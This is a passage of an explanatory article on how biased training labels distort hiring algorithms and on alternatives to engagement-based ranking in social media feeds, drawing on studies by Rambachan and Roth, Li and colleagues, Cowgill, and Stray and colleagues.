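| Productivity, with rejected applicants counted as zero | All applicants | 32.2 | 18.1 |

The true average is 50.5 for both sexes. The first and third models repeat the manager's bias. The second reverses it, because the few women who met the higher standard were exceptional, and the model predicts that other women with the same résumé would be just as good. If the employer hired everyone with a predicted productivity above 85, it would hire all the women with this résumé and none of the men.

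In Rambachan and Roth's model, a biased manager hires a member of the disadvantaged group only if

E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c + τ

The left-hand side is the productivity, Y, that the manager expects from a person given the recorded facts X, the unrecorded impressions U and the group R. The bar for everyone else is c, and τ is the extra productivity the manager demands from the disadvantaged group. In the example, c is about 60 and τ is 20. Rambachan and Roth prove that when a model is trained on the productivity of people hired, its predictions for the disadvantaged group never fall as τ rises, and its predictions for the other group stay the same. They call this bias reversal. When a model instead predicts the hiring decision itself, its predictions for the disadvantaged group never rise as τ increases.

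The theorem compares more and less biased managers, so it doesn't guarantee that the disadvantaged group will end up ahead. Reversal also doesn't make the predictions more accurate. In the example, the second model overestimates women by 40 points and men by 30. The same effect disadvantages a group that managers have favoured. If they had set a lower bar for women to hire more of them, the women in the records would be less exceptional, and the model would make lower predictions for female applicants.

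Bias reversal depends on several assumptions:

- The employer has outcomes only for the people it hired, and the engineer trains the model on them without correcting for this.
- The manager's bias takes the form of a higher bar. Stereotypes, or less accurate judgements of one group, may have different effects.
- The manager acts on useful information that is missing from the data. Without it, women with the same résumé would all have the same expected productivity, and a higher bar would not pick out the better ones.
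- The recorded outcome measures productivity without bias.
- The model can use group membership or work it out from other features. If it can do so only partly, the effect can go either way.

The result also holds if the manager makes random errors of a suitable kind. Rambachan and Roth tested it on New York police records, where bias lowers the bar instead of raising it, because biased officers search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion. They created data sets with different amounts of bias by treating some searches as if they had never happened. As the bias grew, a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband put fewer Black people in the top half for risk, while a model that predicted whether officers would search someone put more there. The test supports the mathematics, but it used artificial bias and did not involve hiring.

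The assumption that outcomes are unbiased could easily fail in real hiring data. If supervisors in the example marked women's reviews down by 10 points, the women hired would have an average review of 80.5, the same as the men. The model would then seem fair because two biases cancelled out. With a larger markdown it would favour men.

Kleinberg and colleagues also imagine a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires only those who interview badly. The women hired would then be worse at the job than typical female applicants, and a model trained on their performance would underestimate women. So an employer who knows only that its past managers were biased can't predict whether the model will overestimate or underestimate women.

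### Bias that comes from the data or the features

A tool can discriminate even if its label is perfect. If the builders have too few examples of one group, for instance because few women applied, the tool will tend to be less accurate for that group. The builders may also collect more useful information about some people than others. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an employer that gathers rankings of four-year colleges, which White students are more likely to attend, but not of two-year colleges, where Black students are overrepresented. More or better data can help with such problems. It would not help in the reviews example, where each group had 100 people and the predictions were already perfect.

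These problems often occur together. Fawkes and colleagues reviewed benchmark data sets for fairness research, from fields including finance, criminal justice and employment. They judged that 69% had a biased or poorly defined label and 85% covered only a selected part of the population. They also checked whether an organisation's other policies affected the outcome, as when a bank charges some borrowers a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. About 60% had all three problems.

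Features that stand in for sex or race cause a different problem, and are especially harmful when the label is biased. A model that never sees an applicant's race may still use their neighbourhood or school, which can be closely correlated with it. Suppose the applications in the review example show each person's quality but give no clue to their group. Someone of a given quality is equally likely to belong to either group, so the best prediction of their review is 5 points below their quality. The model would then select everyone with a quality above 85, or 15 people from each group.

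If the engineers add a feature that reveals the group, the model can predict the 10-point markdown. Its typical error falls from 5 points to zero, and the numbers selected return to 20 and 10. An employer that picked the more accurate model would therefore pick the one that discriminates. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits the health-cost case to study how the choice of inputs matters when the label is biased. Obermeyer and colleagues had shown that leaving out race did not solve the problem in that case.

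Hiding group membership can also make a tool less fair. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss a college that uses teachers' recommendation letters to predict applicants' grades. If teachers write weaker letters for Black students, a model given each applicant's race can learn that these students get better grades than other students with similar letters, and correct for it. A model without that information can't make the correction. Race helps here because the bias is in an input and the label, later grades, is assumed to be sound. In the reviews example, the bias is in the label, so a model given the same kind of information learns to discriminate.

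## What should a hiring system predict instead?

An employer with a biased label can look for a better one, correct the one it has, or change how it selects people from the scores. In the previous section's invented example, supervisors marked the second group 10 points too low, so the employer selected only 10 people from that group instead of 20. These remedies would change that number by different amounts, and each has drawbacks.

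### Measuring the work more closely

A data-entry firm's hiring system could predict how many correct entries an applicant would make instead of how many hours they would spend at a desk. The usual difficulty is a lack of records. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* notes that many companies don't keep comprehensive data on how well their employees perform. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied a large American company that had performance ratings for only 296 of nearly 49,000 past applicants. A good label with a few hundred records may therefore produce worse predictions than a mediocre label with thousands. An exact count can also leave out valuable work, such as helping a colleague.

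Combining several measures can dilute the bias in any one of them. If the employer in the example averaged the reviews with a second measure that was accurate for both groups, the markdown would fall from 10 points to 5, and the employer would select 15 people from the second group. Averaging doesn't help if the measures share a bias, which can happen if the same supervisor writes the reviews and assigns the sales territories.

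In a structured work sample, every applicant does the same task from the job, such as a coding exercise, and is marked by the same rules. This needs no records of past employees, so it avoids both biased supervisors' reviews and the lack of outcomes for people who weren't hired. But it takes applicants' and markers' time, so it is more practical for a shortlist of 20 than for 5,000 applications. A two-hour exercise also can't show whether someone is reliable, and markers who can see applicants' names may be as biased as supervisors. The task should closely resemble the job. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* reports a growing consensus that traditional assessments have some predictive value but often disadvantage minority applicants who would do the job about as well as white applicants.

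### Correcting the label

If the employer knew that reviews of the second group were 10 points too low, it could add 10 points to them before training the model, and would then select 20 people from each group. But the employer can't tell the size of the markdown from the reviews alone. If the markdown were only 5 points, adding 10 would lead the employer to select 25 people from the second group. The employer could estimate the markdown by asking independent assessors to grade samples of employees' work without knowing whose it was.

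The legal position is also uncertain. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned employers from adjusting applicants' test scores by race. Correcting the training labels uses group membership only while engineers build the model, and some vendors already use group membership at that stage to reduce disparities. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* reviewed these techniques in 2019 and reported no known court case that had tested them.

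### A bonus for uncertainty

The best prediction also depends on how the employer will use it. A University of Florida article (2024) points out that designers usually instruct screening tools to pick the best people to hire, although managers use them to decide whom to interview. A tool that picks hires will avoid candidates who could turn out very good or very bad, but one that picks interviewees can include them, because the interview will help to show which they are.

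Suppose one candidate is certain to be worth 60 to the employer, and another is equally likely to be worth 30 or 80. The employer can interview one of them, and can find someone worth 50 elsewhere if the interview goes badly. If it had to hire without an interview, it should choose the first candidate, since the second is worth 55 on average. But interviewing the second yields 80 half the time and 50 otherwise, for an average of 65.

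Interviewing candidates whose quality is uncertain also improves later predictions, a benefit that Li and colleagues studied. They used 88,666 applications made from January 2016 to April 2019 for jobs at a Fortune 500 company, in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés, and 90% of interviews did not lead to a hire. The researchers defined an applicant's quality as the chance that the person would receive and accept an offer if interviewed.

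They trained two models on the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017. Each then chose from the 39,947 later applicants, selecting as many people each month as the recruiters had. After every 100 applicants, the researchers added new interview outcomes to the training data and retrained the models. The first was a standard supervised model, which selected the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The second used a method for contextual bandits, a class of problem named after slot machines, in which a gambler has to try different machines to learn which pays best. It added an exploration bonus:

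score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

B = √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here x is the list of an applicant's characteristics, x̄ is the average applicant, and V measures how much the people in the training data differ on each characteristic. B is large for applicants unlike those the company has already interviewed. Suppose the only characteristic is a theatre degree, which 4% of applicants and 100 of 2,500 past interviewees have. Then V is 96, and B is about 0.098 for someone with the degree.

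| Applicant | Predicted chance | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theatre degree | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Theatre degree | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

The theatre graduate ranks first despite the lower prediction. After the company has interviewed another 300 theatre graduates, the bonus will be roughly half as large, and the prediction will rest on 400 cases instead of 100. If theatre graduates then prove to be poor candidates, the model will select fewer of them.

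The formula contains no diversity target, but it greatly changed who would get an interview. The recruiters' hiring rate below is observed, and the other two are estimates.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Model with exploration bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. The supervised model more than tripled the hiring rate but halved their share of interviews. The model with the bonus more than doubled their share, and its hiring rate was only slightly lower than the supervised model's. Li and colleagues suggest that the rate was lower because the model was exploring. By the end of the period, the two models' estimated rates were about the same.

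When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the inputs, the Black and Hispanic share under the bonus model fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Without race as an input, the model no longer treated being Asian as a very common characteristic, so it gave Asian applicants larger bonuses for their less usual education and work histories.

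The study's main weakness is that it uses hiring decisions as its label. It shows that the company could have found more people whom its own interviewers would hire, but those interviewers may be biased. The limited data on job performance is somewhat reassuring, because both models' scores tended to be positively related to ratings, while the recruiters' preferences were not. The bonus also doesn't guarantee lasting diversity. In simulations where the quality of minority applicants fell, the model selected far fewer of them, but in the real data, the Black and Hispanic share did not decline over the 16 months.

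### Estimating outcomes for people never interviewed

The company never interviewed the applicants whom only the models selected, so nobody knows whether it would have hired them. Li and colleagues approached this problem in three ways.

They first looked only at people the company had interviewed, and compared those the supervised model ranked highest with those ranked highest by a model that imitated the recruiters. Where the two models disagreed, the company had hired 17% to 20% of the supervised model's selections and 5% to 8% of the imitating model's. This comparison could be unfair to the recruiters, who may have already screened out the worst applicants.

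The hiring rates in the table come from a second method, inverse propensity weighting, which uses interviewed people to represent similar people who were not interviewed. Suppose a model selects 100 applicants, 60 from one background and 40 from another. Recruiters had interviewed 30 of the first group and hired 9, and interviewed 4 of the second and hired 1. Each interviewee in the first group represents two applicants and each in the second represents ten, so the estimate is 9 × 2 + 1 × 10, or 28 hires. The estimate is imprecise because one person accounts for ten of those hires. It will also be too high if recruiters chose those four for good reasons that are missing from the data. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely, since recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that the researchers didn't.

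The third method tested that assumption. The company assigned applicants at random to screeners, some much stricter than others. If screeners could spot talent that the data missed, people who got past a strict one should have done better in interviews, but they did not. The researchers then looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a lenient screener. Among these, people with high scores from the bonus model were more likely to be hired than those with low scores, and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

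These checks make it more believable that the models would have found better candidates than the recruiters did, but the company never used either model. The models could learn only from people whom recruiters had also interviewed, so a live version might explore differently.

### Requiring similar selection rates

An employer can also keep the same label and limit the difference in selection rates between groups. *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2024) gives an example in which an employer hires 48 of 80 White applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%). To meet the four-fifths guideline with the same 60 jobs, the employer would have to hire 42 White and 18 Black applicants.

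If an employer must equalise selection rates, the most accurate way in theory is to rank people within each group and take the same share from the top of each. The US Employment Service once reported scores on a widely used aptitude test in this way, but the 1991 ban on adjusting scores by race ended such practices. Vendors have therefore turned to less direct methods. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* examined the websites of 18 vendors in April 2019. Fifteen mentioned bias at least in general terms, seven discussed legal compliance or adverse effects on particular groups, and three named the four-fifths rule. HireVue and pymetrics described removing or reducing the weight of inputs closely correlated with protected characteristics, then testing the model again. They said this had little effect on accuracy. But an input that reveals someone's sex may also help distinguish good from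 bad applicants of the same sex, so removing it can worsen the ranking within each group.

Most of the vendors published too little to show whether their assessments predicted performance. They could also meet the four-fifths rule with a test that worked well for men and was almost random for women, because the rule compares only the groups' pass rates. The review recommends monitoring such differences in accuracy as well.

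Selection limits can also be inflexible. Li and colleagues tested a supervised model that had to match the racial and ethnic mix of each batch of 100 applicants. About 10% of the people it selected would have been hired, compared with about 30% for the two unrestricted models. The model had to choose an average of one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, whether the batch contained several strong ones or none. A limit applied over a whole year would leave more room for choice, so this result is weak evidence against selection limits in general.

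### Algorithms compared with human screeners

The evidence from Li and colleagues is retrospective, but a field experiment gives some support to the claim that an algorithm can choose better than recruiters and also consider a wider range of people. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes the experiment, which took place at a large company hiring software engineers at one location. The company's algorithm had learned to predict job offers from several hundred thousand applications over four years. Among applicants to whom the algorithm gave more than a 10% chance of an offer, the company randomly chose some to interview regardless of what the human screeners thought. Neither the screeners nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

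Candidates whom only the algorithm would have chosen were 14% more likely to receive an offer than those whom the screeners would also have chosen. They were 18% more likely to accept an offer, and those hired were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The productivity result matters most because it suggests the algorithm did more than learn the interviewers' preferences. The algorithm also increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and people without referrals or previous experience.

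This is surprising for a model trained on past decisions, and Cowgill attributes it to inconsistency among the human screeners. Suppose 60% of one type of applicant would pass an interview and 20% of another type would, but a biased recruiter usually chooses the weaker type. The engineer counts anyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure. If the recruiter interviews the stronger type 10% of the time and the weaker type otherwise, 6% of decisions lead to a recorded success for the stronger type and 18% for the weaker type, so the model copies the bias. If the recruiter interviews the stronger type 30% of the time, those figures become 18% and 14%, and the model ranks the stronger type higher even though the recruiter usually chose the weaker one.

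Random decisions therefore gave some of the benefit of an exploration bonus, though less efficiently. The model still underestimates the difference between the types, since the stronger type is three times as likely to pass. If interviewers marked the stronger type down severely enough, the biased outcomes would lead the model to favour the weaker type, however often the recruiter chose at random.

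Cowgill's model also shows that the weights inside an algorithm can be a poor guide to whom it helps. An algorithm that gives inexperienced people a lower score will still help them if human screeners penalised inexperience more heavily. This is a reason to judge a tool against the process it replaces. However, one company's engineers are too narrow a sample to show whether hiring algorithms are generally less biased than low-tech alternatives. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) concludes that it is still unknown whether any are, and which ones.

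A recruiter who reviews the tool's choices won't necessarily improve on them. In Cowgill's study, screeners who saw the algorithm's assessment deferred to it. Dell'Acqua found in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that recruiters were more likely to make little effort when the algorithm's recommendations were very good, so the most accurate tool doesn't always lead to the best joint decisions.

### Asking a language model for the best candidate

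Employers can now paste résumés into a general-purpose language model and ask for the best candidate. In the tools described so far, someone chose the label to predict, and an auditor can question that choice. A prompt that asks for the "best" candidate doesn't specify an outcome, so the meaning of "best" depends on the model's training, which rewarded it for predicting text and for writing answers that people rated highly. The model's choice may reflect what a convincing recommendation usually sounds like, and nothing in the prompt ties it to performance in the job. Mujtaba and Mahapatra warn that a vague definition of a good hire can increase disparate impact.

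An employer can reduce the vagueness by asking narrower questions, such as whether a résumé shows two years of experience with a particular programming language, and combining the answers with a fixed rule. Someone still has to choose the rule and check it against later performance, as with any other label.

Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* reports that AI tools for rating applicants favoured names that sounded white or male. Auditors can test for this by changing only the name on a résumé and comparing the ratings, though the result might not hold for another model or prompt. A tool can pass this test and still discriminate. For example, if it lowers the rating of anyone who has taken a career break, changing the name will make no difference, but it will penalise women more often if they take more breaks.

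### How the law affects the choice

In the United States, a disparate impact case has three steps. An applicant first shows that a selection procedure produces a large difference between groups. The employer can then defend the procedure by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer about as well with a smaller difference.

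The choice of label matters at the second and third steps. An employer that predicts hours at a desk has to explain why hours matter, which is harder than explaining why correct entries do. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* argues that software has made the third step more demanding for employers, because engineers can easily search for models that are almost as accurate but less unequal. An employer that doesn't search may find it harder to claim that the difference was unavoidable. Li and colleagues' bonus might count as such an alternative, although the version that uses race as an input could break the rule against treating applicants differently by race.

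Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove than with human recruiters, who may not know their own reasons. A court could ask what outcome the engineers chose, whether that choice was reasonable, and how a decision would change if one detail of an application were different. A court could do this only if employers kept the training data and the model, so the researchers want the law to require that.

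The vendor may also be responsible. In Mobley v. Workday, a rejected applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. A federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that the company could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software, and in May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

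Other rules require checks before anyone sues. According to Mujtaba and Mahapatra, a New York City law in effect since 2023 lets employers screen candidates with automated tools only if the tools have had a bias audit and the employers disclose using them. The audit compares selection or scoring rates by sex and race, but the law sets no minimum ratio between groups. The audit doesn't check whether the label is sound, so it could miss a bias like the one in the health-cost software.

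The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating the label. It classes recruitment tools as high-risk and will require their providers to examine training data for possible bias. National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties for hiring tools until 2 December 2027.

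## What can feeds be rewarded for instead of engagement?

A platform can look for better terms for its value model, just as an employer with a poor label can look for a better one. A post can earn points for any property the company can predict for thousands of posts at a time. In practice, companies add such terms to engagement and rarely replace it. For *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed two of Cunningham's co-authors on the workshop paper. Jonathan Stray told him that nobody had ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015. Ravi Iyer, who used to work at Meta, said that engagement still dominates the formulas.

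### Quality scores

A post's quality score is the same for every viewer. Platforms may pay people to rate posts by written guidelines, train a classifier on those ratings to score unrated posts, or write a fixed rule. Cunningham and colleagues report that YouTube predicts whether a video is "sensationalistic tabloid content", LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge and advice, and Facebook has looked at how much traffic a website attracts on its own. The value model includes the score with a weight, which is negative for faults such as clickbait.

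Quality terms can reduce engagement at first but increase it later. When YouTube demoted videos that its classifier considered trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the holdout after three months. Facebook did the reverse, removing some quality terms for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active. A launch test of one or two weeks would have been misleading both times, even for a company that cared only about use.

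Classifiers are proxies too, and they may not measure what their names suggest. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, had planned to reward comments for "nuance", but dropped that classifier because it mostly measured length. They also dropped a profanity classifier because it flagged too many constructive comments.

Publishers can also exploit whatever a score leaves out. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. They mainly copied material that had already drawn high engagement. A classifier that uses only the text can't distinguish a copy from the original, so some platforms also score where a post came from.

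### Surveys about single posts

Surveys interrupt users, so platforms ask only a few and rank posts by predictions of how the rest would answer. At one platform in the workshop, the correlation between predicted and actual answers was typically only about 0.2. Suppose that both follow bell curves and a feed picks the post with the highest predicted answer out of 1,000. Its predicted answer will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, but the user's actual answer will on average be only about 0.65 standard deviations above. The feed still does better than chance, but most of the post's apparent advantage is prediction error. Accuracy also varies by subject, so a model that works for cat videos may do badly on politics.

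Even weak predictions of how users would rate a post can help. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it predicted users would say they were "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

However, respondents can only report what they know, so someone who believes a false story may sincerely call it informative. A platform that rewards "informative" posts would need a separate measure of accuracy, such as fact-checkers' ratings. Rating scales also cause problems. Workshop participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and one of YouTube's surveys had options running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", most of them superlatives.

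Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, has described the danger of ranking by engagement as showing people the "car crash we can't look away from", according to Social Media Today. Pinterest surveys users about qualities such as "inspiration" and "relevance", and uses the answers to evaluate new models before launch and to diagnose problems. Comparing the average answers of two groups avoids some of the difficulty of prediction, because the company doesn't have to guess what any one person would say. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* reports that the use of surveys for recommendations is "far from pervasive", because companies worry about noisy answers and annoyed users.

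### Asking users whether they will come back

Several platforms at the 2024 workshop said that predicted survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 conference paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues from Meta, provides some. Their survey, shown straight after a recommended video on a large unnamed platform, asked users how likely they were to come back to the platform for similar posts. They collected 63,708 answers from 18 countries.

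The team first tested whether the answers helped predict who would return the next day. A model using only behaviour and background data was right 78% of the time, and adding the survey answer raised this to 83%. Answers to two other questions, on whether the video was worth the user's time and whether it matched their interests, added almost nothing.

To use the survey in ranking, the researchers trained a simple model to estimate the probability, p, that a user would answer "likely" or "very likely" about a given video. They then adjusted the video's ordinary score:

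- If p is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed bonus.
- If p is below 0.38, it gets a penalty proportional to 0.38 − p, so a video at 0.18 loses four times as much as one at 0.33.
- Between the two thresholds, the score stays the same.

The researchers set the thresholds so that about 80% of the predictions that led to a boost and 60% of those that led to a demotion would be correct. Leaving items between the thresholds alone limits the damage from uncertain predictions.

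In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026. Likes rose by 0.17% and skips fell by 0.19%. Complaints changed more, with reported content falling by 1.4% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. The paper labels these figures both as percentages and as percentage points. Bakhshi and colleagues list only the statistically significant changes and acknowledge that two weeks is too short to establish longer-term value to users.

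The deployed model also has less information than the survey did. Its inputs are mostly predicted actions, past engagement, negative feedback and facts about the video. The survey improves how the model weights these inputs, but the model can't add information they lack.

The question measures whether people intend to return, which is closer to the company's goal than to the user's. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people kept returning to a feed that had become almost worthless to them. The "worth your time" question measures value more directly, but a company that picks survey questions by how well they predict retention would reject it based on these results.

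### Buttons and settings

User controls, such as muting a word, blocking an account, choosing a chronological feed or pressing "see less", let people say what they want to see without waiting for a survey. On most platforms, no more than a few percent of users use any control other than the follow button. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold by adding prompts and making the buttons more visible.

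Defaults have a large effect. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the option on, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. Neither figure reliably measures how many people want to see the counts.

The most useful user control may be the small "x" in the corner of a post. Facebook used clicks on it to train a model that predicts whether a user will dislike a post, and added the prediction to its ranking. In a 2022 analysis, this raised the share of posts that users called worth their time by 3.3% and the share they said led to useful political discussions by 4.3%. It also reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8% to 10%.

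As with engagement, a minority of users supplies most of this feedback, and some of them report or block posts to hurt an opponent or promote a cause. Platforms respond by capping the effect of such signals, or by giving each user a trust score that determines how much their reports count.

### Approval across a divide

Bridging-based ranking favours items approved by people who usually disagree with each other. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, which began at Twitter as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear, so the system fits a model to the ratings instead:

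predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating across all notes, and iᵤ is how generous rater u tends to be. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. X shows a note under the post only if iₙ is high enough.

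The model searches for the values that best reproduce the ratings, with a penalty for large values. It uses no labels for who is on the left or right, so the viewpoint scores reflect whatever division, often political, best explains the disagreements.

Suppose that 80 raters on the left have a viewpoint of 1 and 20 on the right have a viewpoint of −1. All are equally generous, and μ is 0.3. Ignoring the penalty, two notes would come out as follows:

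| | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Overall approval | Viewpoint (fₙ) | Helpfulness (iₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.4 |

Note A wins a majority vote, but note B has twice the helpfulness score. With a cut-off of 0.4, only note B would appear.

Twitter's researchers reported in 2022 that notes chosen this way were rated more helpful and were better at correcting false beliefs. An internal Facebook study from 2020 similarly found that comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side.

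The model can't separate helpfulness from viewpoint until people from both camps have rated a note, and by then many readers may have seen the post. A true correction may never appear if one camp rejects it, so coverage is likely to be thinnest on the most divisive claims. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since both camps can share a mistake.

Applying the idea to a whole feed is harder, because most posts don't attract careful ratings from both sides. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes Sparkable, a small non-profit platform that promotes posts rated highly by users who have disagreed before. It also counts the video site Dailymotion as an example, because it re-ranks videos to include strong or different opinions on topics the viewer enjoys. This is a looser use of the term, since Dailymotion can show a viewer an opposing opinion that neither side approves of.

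### Five new rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues ran the largest independent test of such alternatives, during and after the 2024 American presidential election. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. A browser extension rearranged posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for people randomly assigned to one of the five algorithms, while a control group kept the platforms' own order. The study included 9,386 people and lasted six months.

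Two rankers used Perspective, a set of text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit. "Uprank Bridging" ordered posts and comments by their average score for six constructive qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" also subtracted points for hostile ones:

score = constructive − ½ × divisive − ½ × toxic

The divisive term covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined measure of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. The toxic term averages toxicity, insults, identity attacks and threats. Suppose a well-argued but furious comment scores 0.5 on the constructive qualities and 0.6 on each hostile term, while a bland comment scores 0.2 on the constructive qualities and 0 on each hostile term. The first ranker gives the furious comment 0.5 and the bland one 0.2, so the furious comment ranks higher, but the second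 gives them −0.1 and 0.2, which reverses the order.

The other three rankers brought in posts from outside the user's feed:

- "Diverse Approval" replaced political and social posts with others that both sides would supposedly value. A language model estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. Both scores had to be at least 3, and the lower one counted. A post with scores of 5 and 2 therefore lost to one with 3 and 3.
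- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that broke expectations, such as a well-known liberal expressing scepticism about immigration.
- "Add News" inserted stories matched to the user's interests from 95 reliable outlets, a quarter of them left-leaning, half moderate and a quarter right-leaning. They made up at most 15% of the feed.

The table shows how each group changed compared with the control group. Polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, and use is in minutes a day. An asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5% level.

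| Ranker | Affective polarisation | Reported experience | Facebook use | X use | Reddit use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
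| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

Across all five rankers, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40. The researchers equate this to two and a half years of the gap's long-run growth in the United States. Part of the change seems to have come from people feeling cooler towards their own party. General trust in other people also rose slightly. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, and even the ranker that added news didn't improve that knowledge.

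"Experience" combines questions about whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly or seen something bad for the world. It worsened most with the two rankers that inserted news and surprising political posts. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that more news about the other side may simply be depressing. It also says the rankers had no real round of user testing.

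### How firm the results are

The effect on polarisation is small and not very precise. The fall of 1.5 degrees is significant only at the 10% level, although the full index, which also covers friendships across party lines, is significant at the 5% level. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankers had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one result would be significant at the 5% level. The effect is more likely to be real because all five estimates are in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues also found that reranking reduced hostility.

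Pooling the five rankers gave the study enough people to detect a small average effect. The pooled result can show whether well-informed redesigns help on average, but not which one is best. The differences between the rankers could be due to chance, and so could the weak result for Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to the idea behind Community Notes.

The pooled figures for use need particular caution because they may not describe all five rankers. They are almost identical to a separate set of results for the two Perspective rankers alone, and they differ from a simple average of the five separate estimates, which would be −0.29 minutes for Facebook, +0.13 for X and −0.12 for Reddit. Participants spent only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook in the monitored browser, 3 on X and just under 2 on Reddit. On the published figures, use therefore fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit,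 and rose by about 11% on X.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and only 3,739 answered the final survey in January. The treatment and control groups dropped out at similar rates, so the comparison between them should be fair, but the results may not apply to people who uninstall such an extension within days.

Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, and the extension couldn't change what they saw on their phones. This probably made the effects smaller than they would be if a platform changed everyone's feed. By the final survey, participants had also seen the new feeds for roughly three to four months rather than six. The Perspective rankers started on 6 September, while the others reached X and Reddit in early October and Facebook on 21 October.

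When the researchers excluded everyone who had used X before the experiment, the estimated fall in polarisation shrank to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. The fall may have come mainly through X, though the smaller sample makes this uncertain.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranker, because less polarised users would share hostile material less often, and politicians and journalists would adapt to the new rewards. Facebook's change to meaningful social interactions suggests that publishers adapt. But publishers would be adapting to the classifiers, so they could learn to write posts that score well for compassion without being fairer to their opponents.

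### Whose values should the feed reward?

Hendrix suggested to Stray and Iyer that platforms are making "social engineering decisions" when they choose what people see. Someone who opens an app to follow politics hasn't asked anyone to improve their feelings about the other party. Iyer replied, "Not making a choice is still a choice", and said that ranking political and health posts by engagement is not the natural state of things.

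Iyer is right that there is no neutral formula. When Facebook's staff gave a significant comment 30 times as many points as a like, they also decided what kind of public discussion to encourage. Rewarding engagement is therefore not value-free, but it doesn't follow that designers may reward whatever they think is good for people.

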